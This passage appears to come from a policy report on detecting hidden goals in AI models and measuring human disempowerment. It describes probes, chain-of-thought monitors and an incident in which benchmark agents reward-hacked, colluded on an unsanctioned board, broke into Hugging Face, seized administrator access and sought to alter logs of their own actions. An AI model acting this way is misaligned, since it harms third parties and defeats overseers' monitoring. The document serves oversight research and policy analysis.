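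The investigator found implanted behaviours more easily in models that learned them from invented documents than in models that learned them from demonstrations, and better adversarial training made them even harder to find. Because the training method affects the result, these audits give limited evidence about hidden behaviours that nobody planted. A goal that emerged by itself during a long training run might be easier to find than any of the 56, or much harder.

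Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 10% chance that its supplier's model has a hidden goal. It hires auditors who find 80% of planted goals and never report one that isn't there. Before the audit, the chance that the model has a hidden goal and the auditors miss it is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and the chance that it has none is 0.9. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls to 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2%. But if the same auditors would find only 30% of goals that emerged naturally, it falls only to about 7%. The ministry can measure the auditors' detection rate only for planted goals.

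### Looking inside the model

When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on the activations from examples of honest and dishonest output. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the output if the total passes a threshold. The total is a score for one property that the researchers chose in advance, such as whether the model is writing insecure code.

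Anthropic considers probing a model's activations promising because they correspond to the model's reasoning and are difficult for the model to control. A weaker AI system reviewing a stronger one's code may miss a flaw that the stronger one knows about, but a probe on the stronger model might detect that knowledge.

Developers seldom have genuine cases of a model trying to deceive them, so they train probes on examples they have written or provoked. A probe may then learn something specific to those examples. Anthropic sees a substantial risk that probes will fail on material unlike their training data, particularly when they are trained on synthetic text and then used on text the model produces itself. *Anomaly detection* needs no examples of deception because it looks for computations that are unusual for the model. It might reveal a kind of misconduct that nobody had thought of, but it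 might also flag an honest decision on an unusual benefit claim.

The AI investigator in *AuditBench* could use tools that examine a model's internals. These tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompt the model and read its replies. This does not show that the internal evidence is missing, because an AI investigator may be bad at using it. For now, a developer whose probe detects nothing can conclude that one familiar pattern is absent, but learns little about whether the model has a hidden goal of a kind nobody has examples of.

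### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads this reasoning along with the actions and flags anything suspicious. For example, the reasoning may include an explicit plan to make up a figure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI then reviewed the reasoning from millions of training and evaluation runs and discovered new ways its models had been cheating in training.

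The monitor depends on the model writing down the considerations that drive its behaviour. Anthropic warns that language models don't always do this and may systematically misrepresent their reasoning. A transcript with nothing suspicious in it is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the model reliably writes down its real reasons.

That habit can change between models. In September 2026 OpenAI said that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid its monitors, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. OpenAI still said that it took the trend seriously and that auditors need techniques beyond the chain of thought. According to gentic.news' *OpenAI's New Safety Metric Reveals AI Models Struggle* (2026), an AI-generated summary, the company had reported in March that GPT-5.4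 Thinking struggled to control its written reasoning, and had called this encouraging for safety. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* mentions a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

### When deceivers are rare

Any detector will sometimes flag an honest system. How much these false alarms matter depends on how many of the systems are honest. Suppose a country's public bodies use 10,000 AI systems and 10 of them deceive their operators. A detector catches 90% of deceivers and wrongly flags 2% of honest systems. It will flag 9 deceivers and about 200 honest systems, so inspectors who open one of the 209 cases have about a 4% chance of finding a deceiver. In general:

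share of flagged systems that deceive = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of all systems that deceive, s is the share of deceivers that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest systems that it flags. The table keeps s at 90%.

| Deceivers among 10,000 systems | Honest systems flagged if f = 2% | Flags that are correct | Honest systems flagged if f = 0.1% | Flags that are correct |
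|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 4% | 10 | 47% |
| 100 | 198 | 31% | 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 180 | 83% | 9 | 99% |

Inspectors can run another test on the 209 flagged systems. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, only about 8 deceivers and 4 honest systems remain flagged. But two tests that both rely on written reasoning are likely to make the same mistakes. The example also treats the 10,000 systems as separate cases. If many of them run on the same underlying model, one confirmed deceiver among them is a reason to suspect the rest.

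Even when a classifier's false-alarm rate is low, many of its hits can be wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the July break-in with Redwood Research and reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators ran a classifier over their transcripts to find agents that had considered telling a human about the hacking. Of its 10 hits, 3 to 6 were genuine. If the classifier ran on the full set of about 1,300 transcripts, its false-alarm rate was around half a percent or lower, yet about half its hits were wrong. It was looking for good conduct, but the same arithmetic applies to a search for deception.

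### What detection caught at OpenAI

The break-in began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to break into a target and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR reports that about 1,200 of them found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

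OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents and an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July heavy agent activity brought down a shared internal service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

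The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after another internal alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The June alert was accurate, and the staff found its cause. Odd network traffic may not have looked like a reason to stop an evaluation of hacking ability. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

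OpenAI says that the reasoning monitors it uses now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company is judging its own product in hindsight, when it already knows what to look for. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the European policy centre cep, Küsters argues that being able to detect misconduct in one transcript doesn't mean a monitor can raise a usable alarm across millions. OpenAI's new procedure tells staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This should prevent another decision like the one in June, but each false alarm will now disrupt more work.

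More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined the attack, many after noting that it was outside their task. None tried to tell a human, so any plan that relies on AI systems to report one another would have failed here.

The records of agents' actions are also not fully reliable. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and that about 7% did so in small, obvious trials. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.

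The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. The investigators could therefore read many of the agents' plans in the agents' own words. METR suggests the agents may have left their reasoning undisguised because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought.

### Score-seeking or influence-seeking

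OpenAI attributes the behavior to *reward hacking*, meaning the agents looked for an unintended way to earn a high score. Much of the evidence supports this. No model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. METR used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 participants who joined during the peak hour, and they classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. The agents aimed their deception mostly at automated checks and rarely at people. They believed a scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting an answer they had already worked out.

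OpenAI found that its models had been rewarded in training for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that this probing became more common in one of the runs that produced the research model. It also found that a model's tendency to compromise outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's production instructions and set-up. This suggests that the models' conduct depended heavily on circumstances, although an AI patiently seeking influence would also behave better when it appeared to be supervised.

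Other evidence is harder to explain as score-seeking. Hundreds of these agents cooperated, although Redwood Research had expected score-seekers to have less reason to conspire. They shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR noticed no attempts to free-ride. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were almost certain to make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. One of them reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were already close to zero. Of the 100 participants in METR's sample, 66 also had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Küsters likewise argues that reward hacking does not fully explain what happened, and he stresses that a group was sharing exploits, not a single rogue agent.

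OpenAI says the agents cooperated because it had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and the habit spread to channels it had not approved. The likeliest reading is that most of these agents were score-seekers with a trained habit of teamwork. The motives METR reports centre on the benchmark and the other agents working on it, with little sign of a plan to hold power afterwards. But the agents still took control of a shared service and broke into another company because access helped them raise a score, so the harm to Hugging Face did not depend on whether they wanted power for its own sake. METR's remit excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

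In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. The incident may be the medium-sized failure that Christiano feared people would never see, but outsiders cannot count on hearing about the next one. Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the European Union's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

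### Whether the checker must stay ahead

Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that checkers need to understand more than the systems they check, which implies that detection will eventually stop working. Influence-seeking systems that can out-think the "immune system" meant to catch them can avoid it and perhaps take it over, and automating it exposes it to the same training pressure toward influence-seeking. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy also becomes the best way for a system to gain influence.

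The investigation at OpenAI shows that people already have to automate some of the checking. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), and METR judged it completely infeasible to study them in the available time without AI help. It delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code with a misleading description. The first reviewing agent did not say explicitly that this was deceptive, and another suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the action. METR saw no specific instance of its reviewing agents lying, but was not confident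 that it would have noticed.

This supports Christiano's claim that people will have to automate the checking, and it shows automated checkers judging systems like themselves too leniently. It does not show that the checkers had acquired aims of their own, because ordinary poor judgement would explain the same mistakes. METR found that better prompts reduced these mistakes somewhat.

A checker may also have an advantage without being more intelligent than the system it checks. OpenAI knew how ExploitGym scored its tasks and the agents did not, so hundreds of them worked for days to fool a check that did not exist. A developer can read a system's reasoning, examine its activations, run it again under altered conditions and switch it off, while the system has no comparable access to the developer. Weaker but trustworthy checkers might remain effective for some time under these conditions. Anthropic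 describes a strategy of this kind, *AI control*, which relies on safeguards that would prevent a catastrophe even if the model tried to cause one. It suits models that could do great harm without safeguards but cannot yet get past those of a careful developer.

That advantage lasts only while the developer controls the AI's surroundings. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, and METR could not rule out that they altered some records at that point. Anthropic also warns that a monitor's failures may cluster in episodes where the model is acting maliciously, because the model has subverted the monitor or is colluding with it. The 90% catch rate in the earlier example is an average, and the rate for the most dangerous systems could be far lower.

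Readable reasoning is probably the easiest part of this advantage to lose, because developers can give it up by choosing a different design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes safety experts who were alarmed by Astra's design, a looped Transformer. They worried mainly that if other companies adopted the technique and took it further, models might eventually reason in steps no human could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorable reasoning.

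## Measuring how much influence people keep

The agents in version B of the benefits agency have nothing to hide, so no detector would raise an alarm. But the people around them lose influence, such as claimants who can no longer push back. People have to notice that kind of loss before they can stop it, and Kulveit and colleagues put measurement first among their remedies for incentive-driven drift. They expect it to be hard, partly because there is little to compare against. There is no economy that serves people perfectly to use as a baseline.

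The proposed metrics cover the economy, culture and the state. Governments have collected some of the data for decades, while AI companies hold much of the rest.

### Wages and AI's share of the economy

Labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of GDP in the United States and noted that it had stayed near that level for over a century. Consumer spending made up about 70% of GDP. The two figures are linked because people earn most of their spending money by working, and firms compete for it by making things people want. If wages shrank towards nothing, people might still live well on dividends or state payments, but what the economy produced would depend on whoever controlled those payments.

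Labour share has the longest history of any metric on the list, but it is a crude measure of human influence. The 60% figure is a baseline from before AI agents did much paid work, and a fall of a point or two could come from weaker unions or from growth in industries with few employees. Labour share can also stay level while people lose influence. If a bank keeps its loan officers on full pay but tells them to accept whatever the software recommends, its wage bill stays the same.

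Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to track AI's share of GDP separately from both labour and capital. Ordinary national accounts don't do this. When an insurer replaces its claims handlers with an AI service, the accounts show a purchase from a supplier and that supplier's wages and profits. To count AI separately, statisticians would have to decide how much of what people and software produce together to credit to the software.

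They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money that AI systems spend unsupervised. They give no baseline for either.

### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic publishes something close to a decision count, though only for its own research. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the method. Anthropic went through internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI:

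- AL0: AI plays no part.
- AL3: AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, or "leads": AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works with no person involved.

More than 90% of the work was at a level where Claude collaborates or leads. Anthropic said none of the work it measured had reached AL5.

This is one company's account of itself, in a field where AI is unusually strong, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could let them repeat the ratings.

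Even an accurate figure would not show how much influence the researchers have lost, because a scientist who used to write code and now directs agents with short prompts may have more say over the results than before. Anthropic released other figures at the same time that are more informative about supervision. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before execution and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions it analysed. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed about 50 of them to people.

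According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint on the company's output. Anthropic therefore has an ongoing commercial reason to review less. Doing so would not change a task's AL4 label, which applies whether the supervisor spends a minute or a day on it.

### Content and companionship

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much widely consumed content is still created by people, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems have become. They also want tests of how well AI systems can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies, because most benchmarks focus on technical tasks.

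AI's output is easier to count in software than in most fields, because coding tools often label the changes they make. The Next Web reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, accounts for 4.5% of public commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Songs and news articles seldom carry a reliable label, so estimates depend on detection software or publishers' honesty. Counting items can also mislead, because a million AI-written pages that nobody reads have less influence than one popular song.

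AI companies' usage records help a little. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, Anthropic's September 2025 report found more users trusting Claude to complete entire tasks. A later Anthropic report added data on how much autonomy people give Claude. These records measure how much one company's customers delegate, but not how delegating affects them.

### Sharma's study of 1.5 million conversations

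*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when the study came out in January 2026. The other two researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

They studied *situational disempowerment*, the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. For example, someone short of time might ask an AI system to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and send a draft that doesn't reflect their views.

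A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They defined three kinds:

- *Reality distortion potential*, where the conversation could give a user false beliefs.
- *Value judgement distortion potential*, where a user hands moral judgements to the AI.
- *Action distortion potential*, where a user hands over decisions or messages that involve their values.

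A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. An AI confirming a delusion, for instance, would count as severe potential for reality distortion. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from machine-written summaries of groups of similar conversations.

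Severe ratings were rare. Reality distortion was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300), and the other two kinds each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. When moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential, compared with under 1% in software development, the largest category of use.

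Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to say they regret something.

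The ratings are rough. Opus 4.5 came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". False alarms also matter when the thing measured is rare, as in the search for deceptive systems. If the model wrongly rated only 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for reality distortion, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues say that the study does not provide high-precision estimates.

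Because one week of data can't show a trend, the researchers also classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise. The increase began at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but developed over several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers could not separate the effects of these possible causes.

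Users rated the conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief were also rated above average, but those in which users had acted against their values were rated well below average. A company that judged its assistant by user ratings could therefore see those ratings rise as more of its users came to hold false beliefs.

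The study covers one provider, and it doesn't track people over months because it treats each conversation separately. Sharma and colleagues distinguish situational disempowerment from the permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but they see a link between the two. Before AI agents compete with people directly, people working with AI assistants will probably outcompete people working alone. If the assistants' values shape the results, important work could drift away from what people want even while people are still paid to do it.

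### Laws, officials and voters

To measure how much influence people keep over the state, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how complex legislation is, what role AI systems play in courts, policy-making and security forces, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

The complexity of legislation is a proxy for whether people can understand the law. Researchers could measure it now by counting words and cross-references in published statutes, although many statutes were unreadable long before AI. The evidence on AI's role is mostly anecdotal. Sharma and colleagues mention that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write speeches, but counting such speeches wouldn't show whether the assistants changed anyone's mind. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers only military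 systems and finds that even there, no formal framework clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It suggests that repeated measurements might reveal a loss of human control before the worst effects occur.

Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how influence passes from one system to another, for example through AI's part in lobbying or financial regulation. That would require records from several places at once. According to the introduction to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep up with the technology.

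### A formula for cultural influence

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, turns the cultural proposals into a single index. It has four terms, each between 0 and 1, and a jurisdiction adds them up using weights that sum to 1. The *production* term measures how much of what people watch, read and hear is mainly the work of other people:

production = 1 − (α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Here A is the share of people's attention in one cultural domain that goes to AI-generated work, and α is the weight of that domain. Suppose a country gives video a weight of 0.5, music 0.3 and news 0.2, and AI's shares are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Then:

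1 − (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 1 − 0.44 = 0.56

If the country swapped the weights of video and news, the result would be 0.71, even though nobody had changed what they watched. Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies, whose members are chosen by lot, to set the weights because he thinks experts would impose their own culture's priorities. This would give the weights some democratic authority but make it hard to compare countries.

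The *selection* term is the share of decisions about what to promote that involve meaningful human oversight, weighted by each channel's reach. *Participation* is the share of social time that people spend with other people rather than with AI systems. *Diversity* compares the variety of AI-made work with the variety of human-made work, and cannot exceed 1. Suppose the same country scores 0.56 for production, 0.26 for selection, and 0.80 each for participation and diversity. With equal weights, its index is about 0.61, even though machines make most of the choices about what people see.

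Regulators would have to investigate if any term fell by more than a set number of points within 12 months. Sahoo argues that, if the measurements are accurate and regulators enforce the rule, cultural harm could never spread to politics and the economy undetected for more than 12 months. But this argument only works for fast declines, and the index is meant to catch slow ones. If the trigger is 5 points, a production term that loses 4 points a year can fall from 0.56 to 0.16 in a decade without an investigation. A fixed minimum would catch this decline. Sahoo specifies one for diversity, and local assemblies could set warning thresholds for the other terms. So far he has published the formulas but no measured values.

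### What a person can bring about

Sahoo's production term equates making things with having influence. Formal definitions of power start from what a person can bring about.

One of the older ones, *empowerment*, comes from information theory. It is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. Someone with four switches that each reliably light a different lamp has two bits of empowerment, and if a computer overrides the switches they have none. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this says nothing clear about whether people can reach their goals. For each goal a person might have, they calculate C, the chance of attaining it, counting later success for less. Then:

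individual power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + …)

A person who can reliably attain any one of eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Squaring each goal's probability gives more weight to reliable outcomes. A choice between two certain outcomes scores 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, gives four goals that can each be attained with probability 0.5, so it scores log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

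Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to pursue this quantity for everyone, so they also need a way to add people together:

group power = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

I is each person's power in bits, and ξ sets how strongly inequality lowers group power. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each have a group power of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the total is the same but group power falls to about 0.9. A plain average would be 3 bits in both cases, and it would also fail to show a future in which a few people keep control and everyone else loses it.

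Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers an AI that can only give advice, which the user can always ignore. He writes ε for the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each message can change it:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much the message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and reliance doesn't fade, ε goes from 0 to 0.10, then 0.19, then 0.27. A check on the first day would find no influence, although every later message adds some.

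Oberman sets four requirements for a measure of power in this setting:

1. It doesn't assume a probability distribution over possible goals, because the person has goals of their own.
2. It measures steering, not luck. A person who receives money whatever they do isn't powerful for that reason.
3. Its scale has meaningful ends. The adviser's power is zero if its messages change nothing, and equals that of an AI acting directly if the person always complies.
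4. It allows subtraction, so that one can say how much a person has lost since the beginning.

POWER, a well-known measure by Turner and colleagues, averages over many possible reward functions the best result a person could achieve. Oberman finds that it fails the first two requirements. Empowerment passes those two but fails the fourth, because you can't tell from a loss in bits what the person can still achieve by their own standards. One could also say that A has more power than B if A can do everything B can, but this leaves many pairs unranked, such as a rich person who can't leave the house and a poor one who can. Oberman regards Heitzig and Potham's measure as the closest to his own.

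His own measure is the value a person can guarantee by their own choices, whatever the adviser says. In his simplest example, a person wants to do a hard task worth 1 each round, while the adviser can direct them to an easy one worth 0. The person follows the advice a fraction ε of the time, so the guarantee is 1 − ε, or 0.6 if ε is 0.4.

If the adviser is kind and always recommends the hard task, the person gets 1 every round, but the guarantee is still 0.6, because they couldn't resist if the adviser changed. Oberman connects this to a tradition in political philosophy that treats people as unfree when someone could interfere with them at will, even if nobody does.

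He also defines an overall index of disempowerment, which adds the harm already done to the guarantee lost and subtracts a credit for an adviser that helps. For the kind adviser, the index is 0 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. An official who published only the index would report that nothing had changed, even though the person's guarantee had fallen by 0.4.

The model covers one person and one adviser. It leaves out changes in what the person wants, and skills that fade through disuse.

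### Measuring version B

The table uses invented figures to apply Sahoo's production formula to decisions about benefits instead of attention to culture. The agency handles two million claims a year, each caseworker works 1,600 hours, and the weights are 0.5 for routine claims, 0.3 for difficult claims and 0.2 for appeals.

| What the agents do | AI share of routine claims, difficult claims, appeals | Human-decision index | Caseworkers | Staff minutes per claim |
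|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft decisions only | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 48 |
| Decide most routine claims | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 600 | 29 |
| Decide most difficult claims too | 0.9, 0.8, 0 | 0.31 | 250 | 12 |
| Decide most appeals too | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.08 | 40 | 2 |

The index falls for years while claims get faster and cheaper, so it picks up something the ministry's usual figures miss. It would fall the same way in version A, where the agents conceal their aims, because it doesn't measure their motives. It is also late to register a loss of influence. In the first row people make every decision, but they may already be accepting nearly every draft, so Oberman's ε could be high while the index is still 1.00.

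### Telling help from displacement

The first open research question Kulveit and colleagues list is how to tell AI that usefully extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. The AL3 and AL4 levels come close to marking the difference, but only for one task at a time, and the answer also depends on the definition of power used.

Two of the studies use navigation as an example and reach different conclusions. Sharma and colleagues don't think a person who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost empowerment, because the person can still see the world accurately and go where they want. Oberman describes a driver who stops checking the assistant's directions and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. He counts that as a loss, although the driver's goals are the same and the directions are usually right. Sharma and colleagues look at how things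 turn out for the person, whereas Oberman asks what the person could still do if the help turned bad. For GPS, Sharma and colleagues' view seems more sensible, since a lost driver can buy a map or ask somebody. Oberman's question is better for someone claiming benefits, who can't switch to another agency.

Heitzig and Potham's measure can even rise as the agency replaces its staff. For example, a claimant might want four things, with invented chances of getting each. With caseworkers, the chances are 1.0 for a correct payment, 0.5 for a clear explanation, 0.4 for a hardship exception, and 0.1 for a change to an unjust rule. The squares of these chances sum to 1.42, which gives about 0.5 bits. With the agents, payment and explanation are certain and the other two are impossible. The squares then sum to 2, which gives 1 bit, so the claimant appears to have gained power.

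Heitzig and Potham intend the measure for a much wider set of goals, and a longer list might change the result. But two features of the formula produced it here. Every goal counts equally, so getting a clear letter counts as much as changing the law. Squaring also makes small chances much smaller, and a claimant's ways of changing a rule, such as a sympathetic caseworker or a leaked memo, always had a small chance of working.

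*Relative reachability*, which measures what remains possible in the world, has a similar weakness. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an AI assistant can reduce a bystander's influence while every outcome stays possible, because someone else now controls which outcomes happen. Reachability measures don't change, but empowerment falls. At the agency, the ministry receives the assistance and the claimants are the bystanders. Claimants can still win an appeal, but they can't do anything to improve their chances.

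### Finding the point of no return

Kulveit and colleagues also ask at what thresholds human influence becomes critically compromised, but they don't propose a number. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but adds that a low value describes only the state at that moment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, so those means need to be measured separately.

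The agency shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the ministry decides to go back to 1,000 caseworkers, and each trained caseworker can train five recruits a year, who can then train others. With 40 caseworkers left, the agency has 240 after one year and 1,440 after two. With only two left, it needs four years. With none, it can't start. Payroll and the human-decision index would be almost the same with two caseworkers as with none, but the ministry could rebuild from its own staff only if it had the two. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the last caseworkers still remember how to decide a difficult claim after years of approving batches.

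In Oberman's model, an adviser cultivates reliance only if the session is long enough, and he can calculate the threshold exactly. The adviser tries to maximize the approval it gets from the user over all rounds. A message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises ε by up to 0.01, which slightly increases approval in every later round. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, the adviser gains overall only when at least 15 rounds follow. An adviser that starts with no influence therefore never cultivates reliance in a session of 15 rounds, but it does in a session of 16. Someone who tested it only in sessions of 15 rounds or fewer would conclude that it was harmless.

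The exact number depends on values that Oberman chose, which nobody has measured for a real assistant or a ministry. Still, the example gives reason to doubt that influence always fades smoothly enough for people to see the loss coming on a chart. A trigger based on annual change can also miss a steady decline. If the agency's index falls from 1.00 to 0.08 at a steady pace over 12 years, it loses less than 8 points a year, so a 10-point trigger never goes off. Until researchers can locate the real thresholds, the ministry would do better to set a minimum number of people who can still do the work, and to treat that number as a guess.

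### When people start to manage the index

If an index carries consequences, people have a reason to raise the number without improving what it measures, as with the proxies in Christiano's story. At the agency, changing one form would be enough. If the 40 caseworkers approved every decision in batches and the ministry recorded each approval as a human decision, the index would rise from 0.08 back to 1.00. Outsiders could detect this from the staff time, two minutes per claim, but only if someone published it.

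To guard against rubber-stamping, Sahoo counts oversight as meaningful only if a person has the authority to override the algorithm and the records show overrides above a minimum rate. If the minimum is 2%, caseworkers can meet it by changing the wording of one letter in fifty. Overrides could also fall below the minimum because the algorithm improved, since staff should override good recommendations less often. The ministry could even instruct its agents to leave a few small errors for staff to correct. Better intent alignment wouldn't protect the index from this kind of cheating, because the agents would be doing what their operator wants.

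The other metrics have similar weak points. A studio can put a human name on an AI-written script, and a legislature can shorten its statutes by moving the detail into rules that an AI system writes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that companies will have more reason to get around limits on AI influence when those limits prevent more valuable activity. Companies would have the same reason to manipulate any index used to enforce the limits.

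Using several measures helps, because manipulation that one misses may show up in another. Measures that require people to do something are also harder to fake. Each year an outside body could invent 1,000 claimants with good cases, have the agency wrongly refuse them, and count how many get the decision reversed within 60 days through a person with the power to overrule the agents. This comes close to testing Oberman's guarantee, since it measures what a claimant can secure when the system is against them. The ministry could still cheat by learning which claimants are invented and treating them well, much as some models behave better when a situation looks like a test. So the outside body would have to keep its list secret from the ministry and from the agents that read every file.

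## Keeping people necessary to the economy and the state

An outside body that tests the benefits agency with invented claimants can show how little real claimants are still able to achieve, but it can't give the ministry a reason to care. The ministry used to have one because it needed 1,000 caseworkers to run the agency and taxes from people in work, including people whom benefits had helped back into a job. Several proposals try to preserve that kind of need, or to create it by law where the market no longer does. They aim for *human relevance*, the condition in which institutions still need people's work, consent or judgement to function.

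### What oil states suggest

Much of the case for keeping people necessary rests on a comparison with countries that grow rich without needing their people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten whoever holds power, through votes or revolt. A state that lives on taxes from wages gains from good schools and reliable courts, because these raise what people earn. A *rentier state*, which gets most of its money from a natural resource, usually oil, has less to gain from them. Drago and Laine expect states and companies that earn their money from AI to have the same weak incentive to invest in people, which they call the intelligence curse. They accept that parents would still want human teachers, but argue that the state would lose its reason to fund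 schools.

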